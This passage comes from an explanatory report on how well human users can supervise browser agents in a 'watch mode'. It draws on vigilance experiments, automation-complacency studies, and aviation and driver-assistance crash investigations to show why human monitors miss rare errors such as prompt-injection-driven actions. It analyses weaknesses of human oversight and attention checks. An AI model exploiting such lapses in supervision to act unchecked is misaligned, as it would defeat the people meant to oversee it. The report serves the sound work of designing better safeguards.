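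This finding may be compatible with the meta-analysis, even though the meta-analysis attributes the effect to a stricter criterion. Someone who has stopped thinking about the search will probably keep pressing the key for "absent", because that is nearly always the right answer. The records will then show more misses and few false alarms, just as they would for an attentive person with a strict criterion. It is too early to conclude that mind-wandering is the main cause, because Dewis and colleagues relied on people's own reports of their thoughts, and a target in one display out of ten is still fairly common.

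### Explanations for the decrement

One explanation is that watching uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued for this in 2008, describing vigilance as hard mental work. The theory fits the finding that people do worse when events come faster, and it explains why Mackworth's volunteers recovered after half an hour's rest. It doesn't explain as easily why the phone call improved detection at once, although nobody had rested.

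The opposite explanation is underload, in which the task is so undemanding that the mind drifts to something more interesting. If so, a more demanding display should help, and sometimes it does. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* describes a research programme led by Jack Adams in which people watched complex displays of letters and numbers for two and a half to three hours. With 6 to 36 sources to monitor, detection hardly declined over time, though people still missed many signals. But the experiment with three simultaneous displays had the opposite result, and later work found that extra demand helps only up to a fairly low level.

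Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed in 2015 that people gradually lose the control that keeps their mental resources on the task, so a growing share goes to daydreaming, though the resources themselves don't run out. This combines parts of both earlier accounts, since staying on the task takes effort and the task is too dull to hold attention by itself. It would also help explain how a single phone call could bring people's attention back.

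These accounts do little to explain why people become more reluctant to report a signal. One explanation is that people begin by expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this. If this explanation is right, some of the decline comes from learning, and a rest would not reverse that part.

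Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will account for the decline in detection, because several causes can operate at once and each one's contribution varies with the task. For example, a user might learn early in a session that the agent is usually right, and later stop following what it does.

Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, raised a more basic objection in 2013, arguing that the laboratory task itself creates the decline in detection. His argument has some merit, since few people would choose to watch a pointer for two hours, and experimenters have often altered their tasks to make performance easier to measure, for instance by encouraging false alarms. Klein and Feltmate acknowledge that much of the research seems artificial.

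Still, the radar operators were missing signals before the experiments, so the effect can't be purely a product of the laboratory. It more plausibly arises wherever someone has to keep watching a display they would not otherwise look at for long, a situation watch mode created deliberately.

### How a watch-mode session compares

Watching an agent resembles the laboratory task in that signals are rare and unpredictable, and the user has nothing to do in between. Agents also work at an uneven pace, with a quick run of clicks followed by a wait for a page to load. In experiments, people detect signals less reliably when events come at irregular intervals, because they can't safely rest between them. Like most laboratory volunteers, users seldom find out what they missed.

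The user's task is in some respects harder than that of Mackworth's volunteers, who knew exactly what a signal looked like. A user doesn't know in advance whether trouble will be a forwarded email, a wrong date or an unfamiliar website, so practice is less likely to help. In an experiment described in the National Research Council chapter, people trained for hundreds of trials until they recognised their targets automatically, and their detection then didn't decline. An attacker who keeps changing the form of the attack gives the user little chance to develop that skill.

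Serious errors by a browser agent are also much rarer than the signals in most experiments. OpenAI's published figures for Operator suggested roughly one serious error in 200 tasks with confirmations in place. If each task takes 30 actions and each error is visible in only one of them, that is one action in 6,000, or about 0.017%. Mackworth's pointer gave a signal in about 1% of its movements, and even the rarest group of items in the game included some that appeared up to 0.15% of the time.

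Other differences favour the user. The agent works on the user's own affairs, on pages that change, and the user can stop it and take a break at any time. Some signals also stay visible. Donald Broadbent, one of the first to apply signal detection theory to vigilance, concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over time when the signal remains in view. A wrong date in a draft reply may stay on screen until someone corrects it, but a "send" button may be visible for only a second or two before the agent clicks it.

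Short sessions should also limit the decrement, because a user who watches for ten minutes today and ten tomorrow starts rested each time. The user's expectation of how often errors occur is less likely to reset overnight. In several vigilance experiments, people who had practised with frequent signals later detected more than people who had practised with rare ones, even when both groups then faced the same signal rate. Users who have seen no mistakes from an agent for months may likewise miss more errors, even in a short session.

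## Why people stop checking automation that usually works

Someone who has gone months without seeing an agent make a mistake may stop looking for one. Researchers call this automation complacency. People monitor an automated system less well than they monitor the same task when doing it by hand, usually when the system has been reliable and other tasks compete for their attention. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, where pilots were using automation decades before browser agents existed.

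Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automating an industrial process could add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, so the operator spends most of the day watching a machine that doesn't need help. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, raise the same concern about decisions made with algorithms, where people can also become complacent or over-reliant.

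### Complacency, vigilance and bias

Suppose Anna is watching an agent answer a long list of meeting requests, and it addresses one reply to the wrong person. She has been reading every address and would have caught the error in the second minute, but it comes in the twenty-fifth and she misses it. This tendency to miss more errors the longer one keeps watch is called the vigilance decrement.

Ben would check every address if he were writing the replies himself. But the agent has been right for weeks, so he has become complacent and only glances at it now and then while he finishes a report on another screen.

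Carla does notice that the address is unfamiliar. But the agent has noted beside the draft that the sender recently changed address, and she lets the reply go without checking. This is automation bias, which means following an automated system's advice or output despite contrary evidence, or failing to act because the system raised no alert.

All three users miss the same thing, so researchers have to use different comparisons to tell the causes apart. For the vigilance decrement, they compare early and late parts of one watch. For complacency, they compare people monitoring automation with people doing the task by hand, or with people monitoring automation that has a different track record. For automation bias, they make the system's output conflict with something else the person can see.

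Complacency and automation bias can be hard to tell apart. A user who ignores a strange page because the agent didn't ask for approval fits the second half of the definition of automation bias, but also looks complacent. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both bodies of research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

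### The 1993 experiments

The best-known demonstration of complacency is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. An earlier technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), described the main experiment, which had 24 participants.

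Each participant had three jobs at once. They used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to hold the fuel in two tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges whose pointers normally fluctuated around the middle of the scale. One of the pointers shifted away from the middle sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments.

Software monitored the gauges. When it detected a shifted pointer, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, so a participant who relied on the light would miss the fault too. Participants had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

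For some participants, the software caught the same share of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or nine of 16 (56.25%). For the others, the share alternated between those two levels from one block to the next. Everyone was told to focus on the joystick and the fuel but also to supervise the software, because it was not completely reliable.

Both groups had detected most of the faults in practice sessions without automation, and they did not differ significantly in their first ten minutes with the software. After the fourth block, people whose software varied were catching more than 80% of its failures, while those whose software was constant continued to miss most of them, averaging about one catch in three.

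Both groups had been watching for the same length of time, so time on watch can't explain the gap. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that the two groups did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the group with variable software had not improved its monitoring by neglecting its other jobs. Reaction times were similar too, so that group had not traded speed for accuracy.

The researchers had predicted this result from psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it in a particular setting, and that each similar encounter reinforces that view. People had reason to revise their first impression of the software only if its behavior kept changing instead of staying the same in every block.

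For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off but left it on the display, to simulate a complete breakdown. People used to software with constant reliability then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group. They now had to find all 16 faults in each block themselves, so the faults they were looking for were no longer rare.

By a rough calculation, less reliable software can give a slightly better combined result if people keep checking it. If software catches 87.5% of faults and a person catches a third of the rest, together they catch about 92%. If the software alternates between that rate and a lower one, it catches only about 72% on average, but if the person catches 80% of the rest, together they catch about 94%.

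Within the constant group, people using software that was 87.5% reliable and people using software that was 56.25% reliable did not differ significantly in how many failures they caught. Whether reliability stayed the same did affect how many they caught. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that people check more reliable systems less, though with so few people in each half of the group, it could have missed a real difference. Both reliability levels are also far below what anyone would accept from a product. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could still limit performance after a breakdown if the software had been 99% or 100% reliable, but they had not tested that.

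In the second experiment reported in 1993, participants had only the gauges to watch. Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants detected failures very efficiently whether the software's reliability was constant or variable, so the complacency had depended on having other work to do.

For watch mode, this makes users with a second monitor the obvious concern. Users with nothing else open are in a better position, but the experiment doesn't show that they would monitor a browser agent well, because the gauge task included at least two failures every ten minutes. Watching an agent that goes weeks without failing is closer to Mackworth's clock task, and the problem becomes boredom instead.

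### One failure in half an hour

In an experiment published in 1996, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a single failure to find in a half-hour session, instead of several in each block. People found it less often when they had other tasks to do at the same time, and less often when it came near the end of the session than near the beginning. So complacency and the vigilance decrement can affect the same watch.

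Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice can't overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. A help page warning to "stay alert" is a weaker instruction than participants received in many of these experiments.

Computer aids don't always make people complacent, though complacency is common under certain conditions. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, people looked for conflicts between aircraft, either unaided or with a computer aid that occasionally failed to flag one. The researchers expected the aid to make people less alert and less likely to find the conflicts it missed, but the results did not support this.

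### Pilots who were there to monitor

In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) studied how airline pilots monitor a highly automated flight. Pilots might seem the best candidates for resisting complacency because they are professionally trained, monitoring is part of their job, and their own lives depend on the aircraft. The study included only 16 pilots, according to the law firm Wisner Baum's blog post *Do Airliner Cockpit Computers Make Us Less Safe*.

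The pilots' tasks included altitude callouts, in which a crew member says aloud that the aircraft has reached a particular height. The signal is fairly easy to recognise because the pilot knows in advance what it will be and which instrument will show it. Even so, Jonathan Schooler said in UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?* that he and Stephen Casner were surprised by how many callouts the pilots missed and how often they admitted that their minds had wandered.

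The misses had several causes. In another UC Santa Barbara release (2015), Schooler said that long, uninterrupted monitoring was draining, and that interruptions relieved the monotony but also caused lapses. Pilots' minds also wandered when nothing interrupted them. Brief breaks have been found to restore attention, but nobody is watching the agent during a break.

*Thoughts in Flight*, a paper on what pilots think about while the automation flies, cites more than one experiment in which pilots using a lot of automation could not answer basic questions about their situation. Some didn't know where they were. These results cast doubt on airlines' hope that automation will free pilots to think ahead. A browser-agent user who looks back at the screen after five minutes would have a similar difficulty, because judging whether a click is wrong requires knowing which message the agent is answering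 and what it has already done.

Casner called watching a computer work "incredibly trying, if not impossible, for a human being to do well". The study supports only the narrower claim that trained people missed easy signals in an ordinary-looking flight. It didn't measure how often they would miss something that threatened the aircraft. But if motivation and professional training don't ensure that people make a routine callout, a warning about a sensitive website seems unlikely to make a user read closely for ten minutes.

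### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway in San Francisco, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report the following year.

The aircraft had been too high on its approach. The pilot flying, an experienced captain still training on the 777, selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft begin to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle normally adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, but his actions put it into a mode that no longer did this. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

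The crew had chosen a speed of 137 knots. The aircraft kept slowing as it descended through the last 500 feet, and the airspeed display in front of the pilots showed this. They recognised the problem at about 200 feet but didn't try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

The NTSB's probable cause included the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed, their mismanagement of the descent, the unintended deactivation of the automatic speed control, and the late attempt to abandon the landing. The investigators thought the poor monitoring probably resulted from a combination of high workload, fatigue, reliance on automation, and the pilots' expectation that the autothrottle would maintain the speed, as it usually did. The NTSB did not name complacency as the cause.

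Reliance on automation is close to what Parasuraman and his colleagues meant by complacency, but the NTSB did not estimate how much it contributed to the crash. The NTSB also criticised the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, and the way Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described them. A pilot who has misunderstood a mode may fail to check the speed because he believes the system is handling it, and more diligence would not correct that belief.

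In the four-step chain, the Asiana crew were present and the signal was visible, but they were busy with the landing and noticed the problem too late to intervene. A user could be in the same position if they are waiting for approval prompts that their agent no longer sends, perhaps because of a setting changed weeks ago.

### When not checking is reasonable

"Complacency" sounds like a character flaw. NASA's coding manual for incident reports, which Parasuraman and colleagues quote, defined it as self-satisfaction based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect a signal when the system's design may be at fault. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an aviation consultancy's article on how investigators use the term, quotes their objection approvingly.

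On one view of complacency, the best rate of checking depends on how often the system fails and how serious a failure would be, because every look at one display takes time away from something else. For a system that hardly ever fails, the best rate may be very low. SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, explains that on this view an observer is complacent only if they check less often than the optimal rate, which is very difficult to define.

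Missing an error doesn't prove that a user was complacent. Suppose the best rate for checking a particular agent is one quick look a minute, and a wrong action is visible for ten seconds. A user who follows this schedule perfectly will see only about one in six wrong actions.

The 1992 report gives some support to the idea that dividing attention is reasonable. In another experiment on the same simulation, software took over one of the three jobs for ten minutes at a time. People tracked the target more accurately when the software handled either the fuel or the gauges. They were also supposed to watch for occasional small deviations in the automated job, but they reported only 25% to 50% of them, depending on the job. Less supervision of the automated job came with better work on another, which is normally the purpose of automation.

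Whether watching a browser agent is worth the time depends on the numbers. Suppose that one session in 10,000 contains a harmful event, that it would cost the user $5,000, and that a user who watches has a 70% chance of catching it. Watching then saves, on average,

1/10,000 × $5,000 × 0.7 = $0.35 per session

If the session lasts ten minutes and the user values their time at $20 an hour, watching takes $3.33 worth of time. That is nearly ten times the expected losses that watching prevents, so a sensible person with these figures would not watch.

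The 70% is also a high estimate. With the invented 19% from the four-step chain, watching would save less than ten cents. A watch-mode user who has to keep the tab open can't leave and get back all the time spent watching, but can get back some of it by thinking about something else.

Watching the agent would break even if the loss were about $48,000 instead of $5,000, or if a harmful event occurred once in 1,050 sessions instead of once in 10,000. It would also be worth watching for just one minute if the user knew which minute contained most of the risk, since 35 cents covers 63 seconds of the user's time at $20 an hour.

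These figures are invented, and the conclusion would reverse for a less reliable agent. At Operator's estimated rate of one serious error in 200 tasks, ten minutes of watching with a 70% chance of catching the error would be worthwhile if a serious error cost more than about $950 on average, so early users of Operator may have had good reason to watch it.

### What the calculation leaves out

A tiny chance of a ruinous loss can have the same expected value as a small certain loss, but people who buy insurance knowingly pay more than their average loss to avoid a disaster. A user whose agent can reach their life savings might reasonably spend $3.33 to avoid a risk with an expected loss of 35 cents.

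Other people may bear much of the loss. If an agent forwards a folder of clients' medical letters, the user may lose $5,000 and the clients a total of $100,000. Watching then saves everyone combined $7.35 a session, more than twice its cost, but the user's share of that saving is still 35 cents. Users who consider only their own money will therefore stop checking when other people would want them to continue. This is probably the best argument for requiring supervision in the product.

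Users also can't know how rare harmful events are. Someone who runs one session every working day would need about 3,150 clean sessions in a row, or more than 12 years of use, to be 95% confident that harmful events are rarer than the break-even rate of one in 1,050. Even then, they might have missed errors in some of those sessions.

People can conclude that something is safe after it has gone well only once. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss with a train near Doncaster, England. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site while trains were still running, and nothing had happened. After lunch, they assumed they could do it again. The team later agreed that complacency had been a factor.

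Past sessions are an even weaker guide to the risk of prompt injection, because that risk depends on what attackers do next. A user who has watched an agent handle 500 harmless inboxes still knows little about how it will handle the first email designed to fool it.

The consultancy article also reports that Gemma Innes-Jones, a human factors specialist, proposes replacing "complacency" with two separate questions, whether people perceived the risk and, if so, whether they chose to tolerate it. The distinction is useful for browser agents because some users know the odds and choose to accept a small loss to themselves, while others have never heard of prompt injection and so haven't chosen to accept the risk. A client whose letters are in the user's mailbox hasn't chosen to accept it either.

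Moray and Inagaki's objection is therefore a good argument against blaming the user, but it doesn't justify relying on watch mode, because the agent is still unsupervised when the user neglects it for good reasons.

### Whether a better agent gets a worse watcher

All this suggests that people may supervise an agent less well as it improves, because errors become rarer, users trust it more, and checking becomes less useful. Watch mode would then be least effective for the agents people rely on most.

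A better agent would usually still be safer overall, even if its user checks it less. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one session in 200 and its user catches half of these errors. That leaves 25 uncaught errors in 10,000 sessions. If a new version makes a fifth as many errors, but the user relaxes and catches only a fifth of them, eight uncaught errors remain. Uncaught errors have then fallen by about two-thirds, compared with four-fifths for the error rate.

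Relaxed supervision can cancel the whole improvement only if the earlier supervision was good. If the user had caught 90% of the first agent's errors, only five in 10,000 sessions would have had an error get through, and the new version with its inattentive user would be worse. A developer who relies on people to catch errors therefore can't assume that each improvement in the model will reduce harm to users proportionally.

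It remains a prediction that people will stop checking browser agents that usually work. In the 1993 experiments, people monitored automation less well when its reliability was constant than when it varied, but this doesn't show that higher reliability also leads to poorer monitoring. Participants also watched gauges for ten-second faults, whereas a browser user reads text and often cares about the result.

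In a direct test, two groups would do the same kind of inbox work for several weeks, one with an agent that made occasional visible mistakes and the other with an agent that made almost none. A third group would have to do the work by hand, because complacency is defined as monitoring automation less well than one's own work. Everyone would then face the same harmful action at the same point in a later session, so any difference in detection would come from their earlier experience. Half of each group would also have a second task, because the 1993 effect disappeared without one.

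The test would need many participants, because each person could face only one planted attack. Anyone who caught it would start looking for the next. To distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 35% by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 170 people per group. They would also need to record where people looked and ask what they had noticed, to separate users who never saw the action from users who saw it and trusted the agent. Researchers have followed drivers over weeks of using partial automation, so studies of this length are feasible, and the companies that run browser agents already have the users they would need.

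## What driver assistance shows about checking for attention

The closest precedent for watch mode is partial driving automation, in which a car steers and controls its speed while the driver must supervise. The driver has little to do for most of the journey but must be ready to correct the car at any moment. Carmakers can't measure attention directly either, so they test for something that usually goes with it, such as a hand on the steering wheel, and withdraw the automation if the driver keeps failing the test.

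OpenAI has compared watching Atlas on a bank's website to keeping one's hands on the wheel. Unlike watch mode, driver assistance has a public record of how attention checks perform. Investigators have reconstructed crashes second by second, and researchers have staged failures for drivers who knew they were supposed to be supervising.

### How a car checks for its driver

Driver monitoring systems sense a driver's hands, head or eyes to judge whether the driver is attentive. In 2018, Tesla's Autopilot did this by measuring torque, the slight turning force that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report on a fatal crash, describes the warnings the car gave when it detected no torque.

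The time before the first warning depended on the speed, the road and the traffic. On a divided highway, above 45 mph and behind another vehicle, it was three minutes, in which a car going 65 mph travels more than three miles. The car then flashed a white light and displayed a message to apply light force to the wheel. An audible warning followed 15 seconds later, and another 10 seconds after that. If the driver still didn't respond within five seconds, the car sounded a continuous chime, turned on its hazard lights and slowed to a stop in its lane.

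Autopilot also locked drivers out of Autosteer, its steering feature, if they set off three audible warnings within an hour. They could not use it again until they had switched the car off and on. OpenAI described no such penalty for Operator.

The torque check could warn an attentive driver whose hands rested too lightly on the wheel to register torque. It could also miss an inattentive driver, because pressing any button or turning a scroll wheel on the steering wheel reset the timer, whether or not the driver was looking at the road. Similarly, a user can move the mouse to keep a browser agent running without watching it.

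One Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* had sometimes forgotten to "do the nudging" while listening to music or talking on the phone, and the car had beeped and then switched the system off. Another found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally turning Autopilot off. For these drivers, satisfying the check had become a small task separate from watching the road.

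### What two supervisors were doing

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died. Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. A strategy game was the active app on his phone, and the data use was consistent with online play, though the logs couldn't show whether he was holding the phone.

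About six seconds before the impact, Autosteer turned the car left into the triangle of paved ground between the highway and an exit lane. Two seconds later, the car no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to speed up towards the 75 mph the driver had set. He did not brake or steer.

Earlier in the drive, the car had given him two visual warnings and one audible one for having his hands off the wheel. It gave none in the last 15 minutes, although his hands came off several times for more than 10 seconds. The car detected no torque on the wheel for 43% of the final minute. None of this broke the three-minute rule, so the check still classed him as supervising.

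He also knew about the fault. The car's records show that Autosteer made what looked like the same turn on February 27 and March 19. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds. On March 19 he texted a friend that Autopilot had nearly led him into the median again. Phone logs show that the same game was active on each of his morning commutes that week, with Autopilot on. He could notice and correct the error when he was paying attention, but knowing where it happened didn't keep him attentive four days later.

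The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to the driver's failure to respond, which it blamed on distraction, probably by the game, and overreliance on the automation. It found that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver had contributed by making complacency easier, and it called steering-wheel torque an "ineffective surrogate measure of driver engagement". It also concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if road authorities had repaired the barrier's crash cushion, a safeguard that needs nobody's attention at the moment of impact. Another car had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier.

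Five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a self-driving prototype, and Uber employed an operator to supervise it from behind the wheel. The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

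The NTSB found that her phone had visually distracted her throughout the trip. Police said she was watching the television show "The Voice", according to Insurance Journal (2019). She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the impact. A car at 39 mph travels about a foot in that time.

The investigators also blamed Uber for not doing enough to oversee its operators or counter their complacency. Uber had turned off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking and relied on the operator instead. Any human backstop carries this risk, because a company that believes someone is watching may go without a safeguard that doesn't depend on human attention.

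Crash investigations can't show how often supervision fails, because nobody investigates the journeys on which a driver corrects the car in time. The Mountain View driver's corrections in February and March are known only because he later crashed. The two cases do show that a person can stop supervising for minutes at a time in a situation that could kill them or someone else, and that checking for hands on the wheel may not reveal it.

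### The Autopilot recall and the inquiries since

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes (The Washington Times, 2024). IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* describes three groups totaling 467 of these crashes. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 111, the car left the road after the driver inadvertently switched off Autosteer. In the other 145, the car left the road on a surface with poor grip.

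Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on December 12, 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. The recall covered every model with any version of Autopilot, just over two million vehicles. Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and issued a software update. According to Teslarati, a website that covers the company, the remedy included suspending drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility". NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) lists 98.6% of the vehicles as remedied by July 2025.

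NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024. It concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings had been insufficient for a system that requires constant human supervision, and opened a separate inquiry into whether the update worked. By then, updated cars had been in at least 20 crashes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA had also tested the update with the car's camera obscured, and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

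That test suggests that the update hadn't made the check any stricter in cars whose camera couldn't see the driver, but it doesn't show how well the update worked when the camera had a clear view. Judging whether the update helped from 20 crashes among two million cars would also require knowing how far those cars had driven and how many crashes to expect.

NHTSA has since investigated Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that drivers must also watch continuously. In March 2026 it escalated one inquiry, covering 3.2 million vehicles, to a stage that can lead to a recall. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that NHTSA was examining nine crashes in fog, glare and similar conditions. The cameras had not detected hazards, so the software did not alert drivers quickly. Tesla said newer software would have prevented three of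 the nine crashes. A separate inquiry concerns cars that ran red lights.

Drivers who rely on the car to alert them are at risk when it doesn't recognise a hazard, just as approval prompts don't help when a browser agent fails to recognise an attack.

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) lists 236 reported crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, the most in any month so far. Four of them were fatal. Without mileage data, the total can't show whether drivers are supervising less well or using the systems more.

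Other carmakers besides Tesla have weak safeguards. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published its first ratings of partial automation safeguards in March 2024. It tested 14 systems and rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024). The acceptable system was Lexus's Teammate, in the LS saloon.

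Another system that Lexus offered on the same model rated poor in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, as did systems in the Ford Mustang Mach-E, Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Tesla Model 3 and Volvo S90. David Harkey, the institute's president, said there was little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer.

These ratings measure a car's safeguards, and a car with a good rating could still have an inattentive driver. The institute's protocol, *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024), also covers more than monitoring. It has a section on cooperative steering, which lets a driver steer along with the system without switching it off. This would help the Tesla driver who kept disengaging Autopilot while trying to prove that their hands were on the wheel.

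### Hitting an obstacle with eyes on the road

The Mountain View and Tempe supervisors were looking at their phones, but drivers can also crash while they appear attentive, so even a good check may not solve the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo Cars employees who didn't work on driving automation. More than a quarter of the drivers who needed to intervene crashed, including some who had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

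Each participant sat in the driver's seat of a Volvo that drove itself around a rural test track, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The Volvo drove almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, leaving the participant about three seconds to act. The obstacle had also been visible across a bend 14 seconds before the Volvo reached it, but the car in front then hid it again.

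In the first experiment, 30 people received brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. All of them looked away from the road for more than two seconds at some point, and 11 looked away for more than eight. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In this experiment the Volvo braked by itself, and only one person began steering before it braked.

In the other two experiments, the researchers turned off automatic braking for the obstacle, so the car would hit it unless the driver intervened. They also added reminders for drivers who looked away for too long. In the second experiment, participants first read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their own responsibility. In the third, they had half an hour of classroom training, including a video of the car failing to detect an obstacle. Half of them also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

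| Training and reminders | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, reminders to look at the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Classroom, reminders to look at the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Classroom, reminders to look at the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed. Seven of the nine who crashed despite reminders to keep their hands on the wheel were holding it shortly beforehand. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, but the groups were small. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with the reminders cutting the crash rate by 16 percentage points or raising it by 29.

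Of the 16 people who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Others said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. One person in the second experiment had been about to steer but held back because they thought the car would avoid the bag.

The drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. They gave these ratings after the drive, though, and someone who has just failed to brake may look back and attribute it to trust.

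Experiencing one failure didn't reliably prepare drivers for another. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers didn't correct it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag.

Looking at the road still helped, but it did not always prevent a crash. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. In the second experiment, all five drivers who crashed had been looking at the road throughout the last five seconds.

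People may have been less willing to intervene on the test track because they knew they were in a study, two researchers sat in the car with them, and the inflatable car didn't look real. Some of those who hit the bag said it probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Nobody met the same obstacle while driving manually, so the experiments can't show how much of the 28% was due to automation. The 28% is also not a reliable prediction of how many supervising drivers would crash on a public road.

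The most important finding for watch mode is that someone can see a problem and still wait for the machine to fix it. A user who sees a browser agent enter the wrong amount in a payment form may reasonably expect it to correct the figure or ask for approval before submitting. If the agent does neither, the user who waited has made the same mistake as the driver who waited for the car to steer around the bag. A camera could confirm that the user had read the amount, but it couldn't detect that the user was wrongly relying on the agent to act.

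Under the invented figures in the four-step chain, a perfect attention check would raise the share of present users who are attending from 0.6 to 1. If nothing else changed, the user would prevent 32% of harms instead of 19%. About two-thirds of harms would still get through because users would fail to recognise the problem or act in time.

### The time it takes to take over

A driver who does decide to act needs time to get back to the controls. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator test in which the steering assistance reached its limit on a bend. All 32 participants left their lane and moved into the path of oncoming traffic. They took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to react by steering, partly because they had to put their hands back on the wheel.

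In a second test, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 participants failed to override it with the accelerator. Half of the participants had received the kind of information about the system that a real owner's manual gives. Someone watching a browser agent may similarly have to go from sitting back to finding the mouse and pressing "stop".

Supervising drivers may also respond later because they aren't anticipating trouble. In another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, when supervising automation than when driving themselves. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard forced them to. A manual driver who sees a pedestrian near the kerb may already be slowing down, whereas a supervisor first has to decide whether the car needs help.

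Trust slows this decision or prevents it. *Do you trust me?* cites earlier research linking greater trust in automation to longer takeover times and failure to act. In its own experiment, participants spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself, though a researcher in the back seat was secretly controlling it. When the car later swerved to avoid a sudden hazard, most participants didn't intervene. Doing nothing may well have been right, since the car was already avoiding the hazard. The researchers also inferred trust from this behaviour rather than measuring trust directly. Still, the result suggests that people quickly become comfortable leaving such decisions to a machine.

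### What cameras and earlier alerts can improve

Driving is mainly a visual task, so a camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes is a better guide to attention than a sensor on the wheel. The test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues give good evidence that reminders based on drivers' gaze can change where they look. A third of the drivers without reminders looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, but none of the 16 drivers who got reminders in the second experiment did. In the second and third experiments, drivers looked at the road for 93% of a five-second period shortly before the obstacle, compared with 76% in the first.

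The experiments can't separate the effect of the reminders from that of the better instructions that came with them. In the second experiment, a researcher in the back seat also watched video of the driver's face and triggered the reminders by hand, which was better monitoring than most cars could provide.

Automatic eye tracking is less dependable. *Adaptive automation* describes a simulator study in which software switched automation on or off according to where drivers looked. The tracker sometimes lost track of drivers' eyes, more often with some people than others. The software waited 1.5 or 4.5 seconds before reacting, partly to avoid mistaking a blink for distraction. Choosing that delay involves the same trade-off as setting the idle limit in watch mode.

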